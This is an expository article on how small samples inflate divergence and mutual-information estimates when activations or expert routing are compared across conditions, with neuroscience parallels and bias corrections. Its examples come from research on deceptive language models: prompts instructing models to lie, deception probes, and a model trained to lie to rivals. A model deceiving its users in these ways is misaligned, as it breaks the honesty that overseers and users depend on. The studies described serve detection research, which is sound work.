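# Small-Sample Errors in Comparing a Model's Internal Activations Across Behaviours

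## Comparing activations between two kinds of behaviour

A language model turns text into numbers, called activations, at each layer, and a researcher with access to the model can record them. Researchers often record activations under two conditions, such as honest and deceptive answers, and measure a distance between the two sets. They take a distance above zero as a sign that the model works differently in the two cases. This inference has a flaw that isn't specific to language models and can be shown with a bag of marbles.

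Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of red, green and blue marbles. You might draw 20, putting each one back, and get 8 red, 7 green and 5 blue. You might then draw another 20 the same way and get 5 red, 6 green and 9 blue. The proportions are (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) in the first sample and (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) in the second. They differ even though the bag hasn't changed, so any measure of difference that is zero only for identical proportions will be above zero. Two samples of this size have identical proportions only about once in fifty pairs.

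### What a study records

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer updates. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, turned hidden states into samples in a typical way. They gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer "True" or "False". One prompt told the model that it was honest and should assess the statement correctly, and another that it was dishonest and should assess the statement incorrectly. A third, neutral prompt did not mention honesty. At every layer, they recorded the hidden state of the last token before the answer. Each statement yields one vector per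 layer and prompt, and the vectors from all statements under one prompt form the sample for that prompt.

Single coordinates of a hidden state are rarely interpretable, so many researchers pass the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network whose encoder maps the hidden state $x$ to a much longer vector $f(x)$ with mostly zero entries, and whose decoder rebuilds the original as $x \approx W f(x) + b$. The entries of $f(x)$ are called latents (many papers say "features"), and researchers hope that each one responds to a single recognisable thing. The autoencoder that Long and colleagues used for Gemma has 16,384 latents per layer. They averaged the latents over all statements in a condition and compared the averages by Euclidean distance, by cosine similarity (which depends on the angle between two vectors but not their lengths) and by the share of active latents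 in common. In Llama, on statements about cities, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15. The truthful and neutral averages also differed, but by less.

Latents are easier to read than hidden states, but they don't necessarily separate behaviours better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two at the same layer of Gemma-2-27B and found that deception detectors using latents did about as well as those using hidden states, or slightly worse. With either one, chance differences also inflate the distance between two averages. The averages differ a little in every coordinate by accident, and the Euclidean distance squares those differences, so they add up instead of cancelling.

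In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can also record how each token is routed. In an ordinary transformer, every token at a given layer goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts. As *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes, a router activates $k$ of the $n$ experts, usually choosing separately for each token, and the layer outputs a weighted average of their results. The router multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get one score per expert and keeps the experts with the highest scores. In most designs, it then turns scores into weights with a softmax, which makes the numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1.

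This design is now standard among large open models; Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 as examples. For a sense of scale, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card gives 93 layers, all but one of them with experts, and 896 experts per layer, of which the router selects 16 for each token. A single token thus produces 1,472 expert choices. (Two further "shared" experts process every token, so they carry no information about routing.)

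*GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that the router in Kimi K3 adds an expert-specific correction to each score before it picks the top 16 experts, but weights the chosen experts by their uncorrected scores. The router can therefore choose an expert whose score alone would not have put it in the top 16. Anyone who compares routing between conditions has to decide whether to compare the chosen experts or the scores.

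The index of the chosen expert is a category, like the colour of a marble, so researchers can count how often each expert is chosen under each condition. However, there may be 896 experts, and the divergence that arises by chance grows with the number of categories.

### Entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence and JSD

The measures that researchers apply to such tallies come from information theory. Write $P = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ for the shares of the $K$ categories under one condition and $Q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$ for the shares under the other. The entropy of $P$ is

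$$H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the next draw is. It is zero when one category has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ categories are equally likely. The unit is the nat for the natural logarithm and the bit for the base-2 logarithm. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

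The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over draws from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each draw is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. It has two drawbacks for comparing tallies. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value, and the value is infinite whenever $Q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that $P$ does not, which is very common when a few hundred tokens are spread over 896 experts.

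The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M) .$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to $\ln 2$ nats or 1 bit, for distributions with no category in common. For the marbles, the midpoint is $M = (0.325, 0.325, 0.35)$. The two halves are

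$$D(P \,\|\, M) = 0.40 \ln \tfrac{0.40}{0.325} + 0.35 \ln \tfrac{0.35}{0.325} + 0.25 \ln \tfrac{0.25}{0.35} = 0.0249,$$

$$D(Q \,\|\, M) = 0.25 \ln \tfrac{0.25}{0.325} + 0.30 \ln \tfrac{0.30}{0.325} + 0.45 \ln \tfrac{0.45}{0.35} = 0.0235,$$

and their average is a JSD of 0.024 nats, or 0.035 bits. The true value is zero, since both samples came out of one bag. (Some papers report the square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.156 here and looks a good deal more impressive.)

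JSD is also a mutual information, the quantity that measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Let a fair coin pick the condition $C$, and then draw a category $X$ from $P$ or $Q$ accordingly. Over many rounds $X$ follows the midpoint distribution $M$, so its entropy is $H(M)$. For someone who knows the coin's result, the average entropy that remains is $\tfrac{1}{2}H(P) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$. The mutual information is the difference,

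$$I(C; X) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q),$$

and writing out the logarithms in the definition of JSD gives exactly this expression. For the marbles it is $1.0980 - 1.0738 = 0.024$ again. Mutual information works in both directions, so JSD is also how much one observed category reveals, on average, about which condition produced it. That explains the ceiling of 1 bit, because a fair coin has no more than that to reveal. It also means that whatever goes wrong when people estimate mutual information from few samples goes wrong with JSD too.

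### Three calculations under one name

Papers on routing use "divergence" between conditions to refer to at least three different calculations. These calculations behave differently when the conditions do not differ.

*Pooled counts* are the closest to the marbles. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, took Qwen3-30B-A3B, counted how often its router selected each expert over all the tokens of one language, did the same for another language, and computed the JSD between the two lists layer by layer. Related languages turned out to share more of their routing, and the middle layers differed least between languages. (Since this router selects 8 experts per token, the frequencies add up to 8, and they need dividing by 8 before the usual ceiling of $\ln 2$ applies.)

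*Averaged probabilities* use the router's softmax output over all experts instead of its final choices. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) averages the probabilities over the tokens of each document, then over documents, and takes the JSD between the averages for two languages. Averaged probabilities are more stable than counts, because an expert that just missed selection adds nothing to a count, even though its probability is almost as high as that of an expert that was barely selected. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, considered counts but preferred probabilities for this reason, having found that counts gave "sharper, higher-variance distributions".

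To compute *paired divergences*, the researcher matches tokens in one text with tokens in another, computes a JSD for each pair, and then averages the JSDs, rather than averaging the probabilities first. This can produce a positive result even when the conditions don't differ. Suppose a layer has two experts and, under both conditions, half the tokens go to one expert with certainty and half to the other. The pooled distributions are identical, so their JSD is zero. But if tokens are paired at random across the conditions, half the pairs go to the same expert and have a JSD of zero, while the other half go to different experts and have a JSD of $\ln 2$. The average is 0.35 nats, half the maximum. The average of the paired JSDs can never be smaller than the JSD of the averaged probabilities, because JSD is a jointly convex function of the two distributions.

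The 0.35 measures the large variation in routing from one token to the next. Bandarkar and colleagues name part of speech, token type and position among the causes of this variation. It is not a small-sample error, so a million more tokens would not change it. A paired divergence between conditions therefore means little without the same measurement for pairs within one condition.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, did this for harmful and benign requests. They rewrote each harmful request as a benign one with nearly the same wording, so that instructions for stealing someone's identity became instructions for getting a legal identity. Then they computed the JSD between the router's probabilities at each token position and averaged over positions and layers. The average was 0.1006 for the matched harmful–benign pairs, 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests, and 0.2282 for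 random pairs of benign requests. Random pairs of the same kind differed more than twice as much as the matched pairs, so the 0.1006 alone isn't evidence that the router treats harmful requests differently.

This comparison shows that topic and wording affect the router more than intent does, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. It does not show whether intent affects the router at all, because only the random pairs differ in topic. To isolate the effect of intent, the comparison would need a baseline of benign request pairs that share a topic and differ by a few words. Matching tokens by position also adds some noise, because inserting a word in a rewrite shifts every token after it.

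*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) comes closer to a like-for-like baseline. It takes 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a target word and compares how many experts overlap when the word has the same sense and when it has different senses. The overlap is lower for different senses. Ordinary variation between sentences affects both groups, so this difference is more informative than either overlap figure alone.

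Some paired divergences don't need such a baseline. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) compares how two checkpoints (saved versions) of a model route the same token in the same text, so the average divergence is exactly zero if the checkpoints route identically. Bandarkar and colleagues used a looser pairing, by sentence, because the tokens of a sentence and its translation do not line up. They averaged probabilities within each sentence, compared the sentence with its English counterpart, and then averaged over sentences. This removes most of the variation between tokens but leaves the variation between sentences.

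### Bias, variance and chance

If someone repeated the exercise with the 20 marbles many times, drawing two fresh samples each time, the JSDs would scatter around an average of about 0.025 nats. The true value is zero, so the estimate has a bias of about 0.025 nats. Bias is the gap between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value, and variance measures the scatter around that average. Averaging the JSDs from a thousand repetitions would remove nearly all the scatter but not the bias, because JSD can't go below zero and chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Larger samples reduce both bias and variance.

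The null hypothesis is the assumption that the conditions do not differ. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if that assumption holds. Two samples from a single bag give a JSD of 0.024 or more about four times in ten, so the p-value of the marble result is about 0.4, which is too high to support any conclusion. A small p-value means the data would be surprising under the null hypothesis. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of a difference.

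In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a small English–German model with eight experts in each of four layers and asked whether routing depends on a token's linguistic category (lexical, grammatical or syntactic). Their null hypothesis is that the distribution over experts is the same for every category, so the mutual information between expert and category is zero. They estimated the mutual information from averaged router probabilities on 12,000 test items, and at layer 5 it was 0.1148. To estimate the chance level, they shuffled the category labels 1,000 times and recomputed it each time. The shuffled values averaged 0.0003, which is necessarily above zero but tiny because there are so many items and only eight experts. No shuffled value reached the observed one, which gives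 a p-value of about 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles allow.

### Is there a difference, how large is it, and what causes it?

A claim that a model "works differently" when it deceives usually combines three questions: whether activations differ between the conditions at all, how large the difference is, and whether the deception causes it. These questions need different evidence, and good evidence on one can leave the others unanswered.

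A p-value helps judge whether a difference exists, but it doesn't measure the size of that difference. In the model that Gopinath and colleagues trained, the mutual information at layer 7 was 0.0207, less than a fifth of the value at layer 5, yet the p-value was the same for both. With enough data, even a difference too small to matter will be statistically significant. Measuring the size of a difference requires an estimate corrected for bias and some indication of its uncertainty.

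The cause is harder to identify, and more data may not help. Gopinath and colleagues ran their analysis on a model whose router they had frozen before training and found a mutual information of 0.0274 at layer 5, about a quarter of the full value. Tokens of different categories are different words with different hidden states, so even an untrained router will send them to somewhat different experts. That part of the effect is real and reproducible, but it is not evidence that the router learned anything about grammar.

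Studies of honesty face the same difficulty, because the usual way to make a model deceive is to tell it to. The prompts that Long and colleagues used differ in wording ("honest" against "dishonest", "correctly" against "incorrectly") as well as in the behaviour they produce, and activations respond to wording. Their comparison of truthful and neutral prompts is a partial check. Those prompts also differ in wording, but the model answers nearly the same way under both. The activations still shift, though less than under the deceptive prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 16 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts for particular kinds of deception. As further checks, it includes 7 control pairs for behaviours that are not deceptive and 34 pairs that vary only how the instruction is framed.

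A shift towards one expert is hard to interpret because an expert usually responds to more than one subject. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that best predict when the router selects it and grouped them by similarity. The latents would form one cluster if each expert had a single subject, but they formed about 11 on average in both OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. If a model uses an expert more under deceptive prompts, the cause could therefore be any of about a dozen unrelated things that those prompts happen to contain.

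*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a clean result can suggest the wrong cause. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model until it lied on every rival trial, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the true bit from activations on ally trials and tested it on rival trials. The probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of a 1 above a random example of a 0. Guessing gives 0.5. At the final layer the probe scored 0.006, meaning it almost always ranked the 0 above the 1, which makes it look as if the model had learned to hide the truth.

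On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on these trials may be tracking either one, and on rival trials the two are opposites. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, it recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels, but it does show that the activations still contained the information. Collecting more ally trials would not have exposed the mistake, because the two labels agree on all of them.

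## Neural spike counts: why divergences from few samples are too large

Neuroscientists encountered chance divergences decades before anyone compared activations in language models. A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly the same shape. To measure how much information spikes carry about a stimulus, experimenters present several stimuli many times each, count the spikes after each presentation (a trial), and estimate the mutual information between stimulus and spike count. With two stimuli shown equally often, the mutual information equals the JSD between the two spike-count distributions. The stimulus corresponds to the condition and the spike count to the category.

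The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, uses the observed frequencies in the formula in place of the true probabilities. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, tested it on a simulated neuron that fires between 0 and 9 spikes, with all ten counts equally likely whichever of two stimuli is present. The spikes carry no information about the stimulus, so the true value is zero. But with 40 trials per stimulus, the observed frequencies differed by chance, and in one example a high count seemed to indicate the first stimulus. Over 5,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged above zero.

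The psychologist George Miller published a formula for this error in 1955. In 1995, Treves and Panzeri calculated it as a series in inverse powers of the sample size (*The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*). They had in mind recordings from mammalian cortex, where trials are scarce. Panzeri and Treves (1996) reported in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* that the error in those recordings was sometimes as large as the information itself.

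A plug-in estimate can need many more trials per stimulus than there are possible responses. Ince and colleagues simulated eight neurons so that they could generate as many trials as they liked. They took the firing probabilities from recordings of neurons in the touch area of a rat's cortex, made while its whiskers vibrated in one of 13 ways. In a window of a few milliseconds, each neuron either fires or doesn't, so the eight together have $2^8 = 256$ possible responses. The bias became negligible only at about 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 for every possible response, which adds up to more than 100,000 trials for the 13 stimuli.

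The bias could also lead neuroscientists to the wrong answer about whether the timing of spikes carries information that their number does not. The same number of spikes can form many temporal patterns, so a timing code has many more categories than a counting code and a larger bias. Ince and colleagues warn that timing can therefore look important when it isn't. The same problem arises when comparing a layer with 8 experts to one with 128.

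### Deriving the bias

Suppose that two conditions do not differ, so both samples come from a single distribution over $K$ categories with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. One sample has $n$ independent observations and the other has $m$. Write $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ for the observed shares of category $i$, $d_i = \hat p_i - \hat q_i$ for their difference, and $\bar p_i$ for their midpoint. Then $\hat p_i = \bar p_i + d_i/2$, and the divergence of the first sample from the midpoint is

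$$D(\hat P \,\|\, \hat M) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\bar p_i + \tfrac{d_i}{2}\right) \ln\left(1 + \tfrac{d_i}{2 \bar p_i}\right).$$

For small $x$, $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x - x^2/2$. Substituting this and dropping everything beyond the squares leaves

$$D(\hat P \,\|\, \hat M) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\frac{d_i}{2} + \frac{d_i^2}{8 \bar p_i}\right).$$

Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the $d_i$ add up to zero and only the squared terms remain. The second sample has $-d_i$ in place of $d_i$, which gives the same squares. JSD is the average of the two divergences, so it is also about $\sum_i d_i^2 / (8 p_i)$, where the true probability $p_i$ replaces the midpoint.

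It remains to find the average size of $d_i^2$. The share of a category in $n$ independent draws has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, and the variances of the two samples add up, so the average of $d_i^2$ is $p_i(1-p_i)\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)$. Dividing by $8p_i$ cancels the probability in front, and the remaining factors $1 - p_i$ sum to $K - 1$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}] \approx \frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right), \qquad \text{or} \quad \frac{K-1}{4n} \quad \text{when } n = m.$$

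To this order, the result is the same whether the categories are equally likely or a few of them dominate. The formula gives $2/80 = 0.025$ nats for the marbles, as before, and $9/160 = 0.056$ nats, or 0.08 bits, for the simulated neuron with 10 categories and 40 trials.

The bias persists when the conditions really do differ. For $S$ conditions and $N$ observations in total, Panzeri and Treves give the leading term, here in nats, as

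$$\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{s=1}^{S} R_s - R - (S-1)\right],$$

where $R_s$ is the number of categories that can occur under condition $s$ and $R$ is the number that can occur at all. With two conditions, $N = 2n$, and all $K$ categories possible under both, this is $(K-1)/(4n)$ again. The smaller the real difference, the more the bias matters. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, works through an insurance example with three age groups and four classes of claim. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, and with 100 policyholders the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.03, three times the quantity it is supposed to measure.

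### An example with 128 categories

If we record the top expert in a 128-expert layer for 500 independent tokens under each condition, and the conditions do not differ, the formula gives an average JSD of $127/2000 = 0.064$ nats, or 0.092 bits. Tokens from one prompt are not independent, which matters later for the benign and harmful prompts in Mixtral.

The likelihood-ratio test shows how widely results scatter around this average. The test compares how probable the data are if each condition has its own distribution with how probable they are if both share one. Twice the logarithm of that ratio is exactly $4n$ times the plug-in JSD. By a theorem of the statistician Samuel Wilks, in large samples with no real difference this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $K-1$ squared standard normal variables. Its mean is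 $K-1$, so dividing by $4n$ gives the bias formula again, as Bâ points out for mutual information in general. Its variance is $2(K-1)$, so the standard deviation of the JSD is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}{4n} = \frac{\sqrt{254}}{2000} = 0.008 \text{ nats}.$$

The average is therefore eight standard deviations above zero. A researcher who repeats the experiment with new tokens will get about 0.064 again, and may mistake the agreement for a successful replication.

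Because the bias falls only in proportion to $1/n$, reducing it below 0.001 nats requires about 31,750 samples per condition. A Kimi K3 layer, which has 896 experts, requires about 224,000.

The harm from an upward bias depends on how the estimate is used. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, derives the corresponding formula for a penalty on how much a classifier's outputs depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. Xu considers the plug-in estimate conservative because it tends to overstate this dependence. That view is reasonable for a fairness penalty, but in a study claiming that a model works differently when it deceives, the same bias makes the evidence for the claim look stronger than it is.

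### When the samples are too small for the formula

The derivation assumes that chance differences are small compared with the probabilities, which requires every category to appear many times. With 50 samples per condition, each of the 128 categories appears only 0.4 times on average. The formula then gives 0.635 nats, close to the maximum possible value of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and with fewer than 46 samples per condition it gives values above that maximum.

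When all categories are equally likely, there is an exact expression for the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}] = \ln 2 + \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 + B_{n-1})] - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 + B_{2n-1})],$$

where $B_r$ is the number of times a given category turns up in $r$ draws. For 128 categories and no real difference, it gives these values in nats:

| Samples per condition | Formula | Exact average | Left after subtracting the formula |
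|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.635 | 0.477 | −0.158 |
| 125 | 0.254 | 0.293 | 0.039 |
| 250 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

With 500 samples, the formula's estimate is about a tenth too low. With 50, it is a third too high, and subtracting it gives a negative divergence. The exact average is 0.477, more than two thirds of the maximum, even though both samples come from the same source. Most observed categories appear in only one of the two samples, so they seem to belong to only one condition.

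Adding further terms of the series doesn't fix the formula when the first term is inaccurate. Panzeri and Treves found that the later terms become huge in that case, and are negligible when the first term works well. The OLMoE case that follows uses a simulation of the null hypothesis instead, which avoids the series.

### Unequal samples

Studies often have more data for one condition than for another, for example because a model rarely deceives. The bias depends on $\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{m}$, so most of it comes from the smaller sample. With 128 categories and 500 samples in the smaller condition, the bias stays above $127/4000 \approx 0.032$ nats however much data the other condition has.

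This bias distorts comparisons between divergences when sample sizes differ. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 honest, 5,000 neutral and 500 deceptive answers, one token from each, and routing is the same in all three conditions. The average JSD is 0.006 nats between honest and neutral answers but 0.035 between honest and deceptive ones. The gap comes entirely from the sample sizes, yet it makes deception appear to change routing more than five times as much as a neutral prompt does. Drawing 500 answers at random from each of the larger sets makes the comparison fair, but it increases the bias in every divergence.

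Some software computes mutual information directly from the table of counts, which weights each condition by its number of samples. The bias is then $(K-1)/(2(n+m))$, or 0.012 nats for 5,000 and 500 samples. However, unequal weights change the quantity being estimated. Its maximum drops from 0.693 to 0.305 nats in this case, so weighted and unweighted values are not comparable.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and unseen categories

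Small samples bias the Kullback–Leibler divergence more than the JSD. When every category is well populated, the same derivation gives a bias of $\tfrac{K-1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{n}+\tfrac{1}{m}\right)$, four times that of the JSD. But with 128 equally likely categories and 500 samples per condition, about nine times in ten the sample from $Q$ lacks a category that the sample from $P$ contains, which makes the plug-in estimate infinite. Because the estimate can be infinite, its average and bias are infinite too.

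A common fix is to replace zero probabilities with a tiny constant such as $10^{-10}$. This makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the constant, and the data provide no basis for choosing it. In the same example, about 2.5 categories are missing from the second sample on average. These missing categories add about 0.18 nats to the estimate with a constant of $10^{-6}$ and about 0.36 nats with $10^{-10}$, although the true divergence is zero.

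Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that no estimator can solve this in general, because the worst-case squared error over all pairs of distributions with a finite divergence is infinite at any sample size. They call an estimator consistent if its worst-case squared error over the pairs being considered shrinks to zero as the samples grow along with the number of categories, so no estimator is consistent over all pairs with a finite divergence.

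Their argument uses only two categories. Let $P = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and consider two candidates for $Q$. The first category has probability $e^{-s}$ under $Q_1$ and $1/(2s)$ under $Q_2$. For $s = 100{,}000$, these probabilities are effectively zero and 1 in 200,000. A thousand samples from either candidate will almost certainly contain only the second category, so no method can reliably tell the candidates apart. Yet the divergence of $P$ from $Q_1$ is about 50,000 nats, while its divergence from $Q_2$ is about 5.4. Any estimate must therefore be badly wrong for at least one of them, and the gap grows without limit as $s$ increases.

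Bu and colleagues show that the divergence can still be estimated if no category is more than $f$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. They add a constant $c$ to every count from $Q$, so a category seen $N_i$ times in $n$ samples gets the probability $(N_i + c)/(n + Kc)$. The values of $c$ they analyse are around 1, so an unseen category gets a probability of roughly $1/n$, which is plausible for something that did not occur in $n$ draws. This estimator is consistent if the sample from $P$ grows faster than both $K$ and the squared logarithm of $f$, and the sample from $Q$ grows faster than $Kf$. For JSD, this ratio is always limited, because no category can be more than twice as likely under $P$ as under the midpoint.

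### Correcting the estimate

Most corrections for JSD start by writing it as a difference of entropies, $H(M) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$. Plug-in entropy is too low by about $(K-1)/(2n)$ for $n$ samples, because chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities. The midpoint $M$ is estimated from both samples, so its entropy is too low by only half as much. Subtracting the average of $H(P)$ and $H(Q)$, which is too low by more, leaves JSD too high by about $(K-1)/(4n)$. Correcting the three entropies therefore corrects JSD, but the corrections must be precise because JSD is usually much smaller than any of the entropies.

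The *Miller–Madow* correction adds $(\hat K - 1)/(2n)$ to each entropy. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) describes a version in which $\hat K$ is the number of categories that appeared in the data. The correction works if nearly all the categories have appeared. With 128 equally likely categories and 500 samples per condition, it lowers the average JSD from 0.070 to 0.009 nats. With 50 samples per condition, only about 42 of the categories appear in each condition, and the correction lowers the average from 0.477 to 0.415 nats, so most of the bias remains.

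Counting all 128 categories instead overcorrects when some of them can't occur under a condition, because it subtracts bias for experts that the condition never uses and that therefore add none. The *Panzeri–Treves* correction therefore estimates how many categories are possible under each condition. For each candidate number, it assigns some probability to the unseen categories and calculates how many different categories a sample of the given size would contain on average. The formula then uses the candidate for which this average is closest to the observed number.

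Panzeri and Treves tested this on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response categories, many of which were empty for some stimuli. The plug-in estimate needed about 256 trials per stimulus to come within a few per cent of the true information. With their correction, 16 trials were enough. Corrections that counted only the observed categories, or all of them, did little better than no correction. Golomb, Hertz and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can We Estimate the Information Carried in Neuronal Responses*, tested the correction on a harder case, using simulated visual neurons with 32 stimuli and 16 to 128 trials per stimulus, and took the true value from a million trials per stimulus. For responses described by three numbers instead of one, the corrected estimates came within 0.05 to 0.1 bits, about 10% of the total. That is accurate enough to show that a neuron carries about 1 bit,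 but not to detect a difference of 0.05 bits between two codes. The correction fails when there are fewer trials than categories, because it relies on the first term of the series.

*Extrapolation* makes no assumption about the number of categories. The researcher computes the estimate on all the data, on halves and on quarters, fits the curve $I + a/n + b/n^2$ to the averages, and reads off $I$, the value for an infinite sample. This amounts to the weighted sum

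$$\tfrac{8}{3} I_{n} - 2 I_{n/2} + \tfrac{1}{3} I_{n/4}.$$

The curve must also fit the estimates from quarters of the data, so the method needs more data than it appears to. With 500 samples and 128 categories, a quarter has 125 samples, fewer than one per category. Putting the exact averages into the sum gives −0.024 nats, further from zero than the 0.007 nats left after subtracting the simple formula. The jackknife works on the same principle but leaves out one observation at a time instead of half the data.

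The *Chao–Shen* estimator comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the diversity of species in a habitat without having seen them all. It uses the number of categories seen exactly once to estimate the sample's coverage, meaning the total probability of the categories seen so far. In 50 draws from 128 equally likely categories, about 34 categories appear once, so the estimated coverage is $1 - 34/50 = 0.32$, which is also about the true value. The estimator then scales down the observed frequencies by the coverage and gives extra weight to rare categories to make up for similar ones that the sample missed. It fails if every category in the sample appears exactly once, because the estimated coverage is then zero. It can also still underestimate the entropy when there is a long tail of much rarer categories, because it extrapolates from the rare categories in the sample.

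The *Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek* estimator is Bayesian: it starts from a prior, a distribution of plausibility over all possible sets of probabilities, and updates it with the data. Nemenman and colleagues chose a prior that makes all values of the entropy about equally plausible. A prior that made all sets of probabilities equally plausible would fix the answer before any data came in, because with many categories nearly all such sets have about the same entropy. The method does not need large samples, and Ince and colleagues found it especially effective on the simulated rat neurons, though it takes more work to program than the others. If the real frequencies fall off in a way that is unlikely under the prior, the estimate can be wrong with no sign of the error. Also, making all values of each entropy about equally plausible doesn't do the same for the difference between two entropies.

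*Minimax* estimators are designed to minimise the worst-case error. A sample of size $n$ allows an unbiased estimate of any polynomial in $p$ up to degree $n$, but not of $p \ln p$. For rare categories, where the plug-in estimate is worst, these estimators therefore replace the logarithmic expression with a close polynomial approximation. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, Bu and colleagues show that this reduces the worst-case bias by a factor of order $\log K$ and that no estimator can improve on that order. For $K = 128$, the logarithm is only about 5, and the theorem does not specify constant factors, so the gain in a particular study could be small. Their estimator also requires knowing $K$ and, for the proof to hold, the limit $f$ on the ratio of probabilities.

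In *shuffle subtraction*, the researcher measures the bias by shuffling the labels, as Gopinath and colleagues did, to find the chance level, then subtracts that level from the original estimate. If the conditions do not differ, this works at any sample size. With 50 samples and 128 categories, for example, the shuffled average and the original estimate will both be about 0.48 nats.

If the conditions do differ, shuffling can subtract too much. Suppose one condition uses 64 of the experts and the other uses the remaining 64. The true JSD is $\ln 2$, and since the samples have no category in common, the plug-in estimate is also exactly $\ln 2$. Shuffling mixes the two sets of experts and creates a bias that the original estimate didn't have. With 50 samples per condition, the researcher would subtract 0.48 from 0.69 and report 0.21 nats for the largest possible difference. For this reason,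 Panzeri and Treves accept shuffle subtraction only when every category can occur under every condition.

A different method with a similar name, the shuffled information estimator, applies to responses with several parts, such as eight neurons recorded together. It shuffles trials of the same stimulus separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations between neurons but preserves the relation to the stimulus. The estimator adds an entropy computed from the shuffled trials and subtracts one computed by multiplying the neurons' individual probabilities. With unlimited data the two terms would cancel, but in small samples their biases differ, and the difference offsets most of the original bias. *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) recommends combining the estimator with one of the general corrections,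 and reports unbiased estimates with as few trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. For the rat neurons, that means 256 trials instead of 8,192. The method doesn't apply to the simplest routing counts, because the index of a single expert has no parts to shuffle.

### What a correction costs, and what it can't do

Subtracting a fixed number such as $(K-1)/(4n)$ shifts every estimate equally and leaves the variance unchanged. Bâ concludes from this that correction does not increase variance, whereas Ince and colleagues write that all the correction techniques do. Bâ's conclusion holds when the number of categories is known in advance. The methods used in neuroscience estimate the correction from the same limited data, and the error in that estimate adds to the variance. With extrapolation, for example, the weighted sum above has exactly twice the standard deviation of the plug-in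 estimate if the conditions do not differ and the samples are large.

Error bars usually reflect only the scatter between repetitions and omit any remaining bias. Paninski shows that when there are many categories relative to samples, standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error, and estimates are probably still biased after correction. Collecting more data doesn't help if the researcher increases the number of categories in proportion, because $(K-1)/(4n)$ then stays nearly the same.

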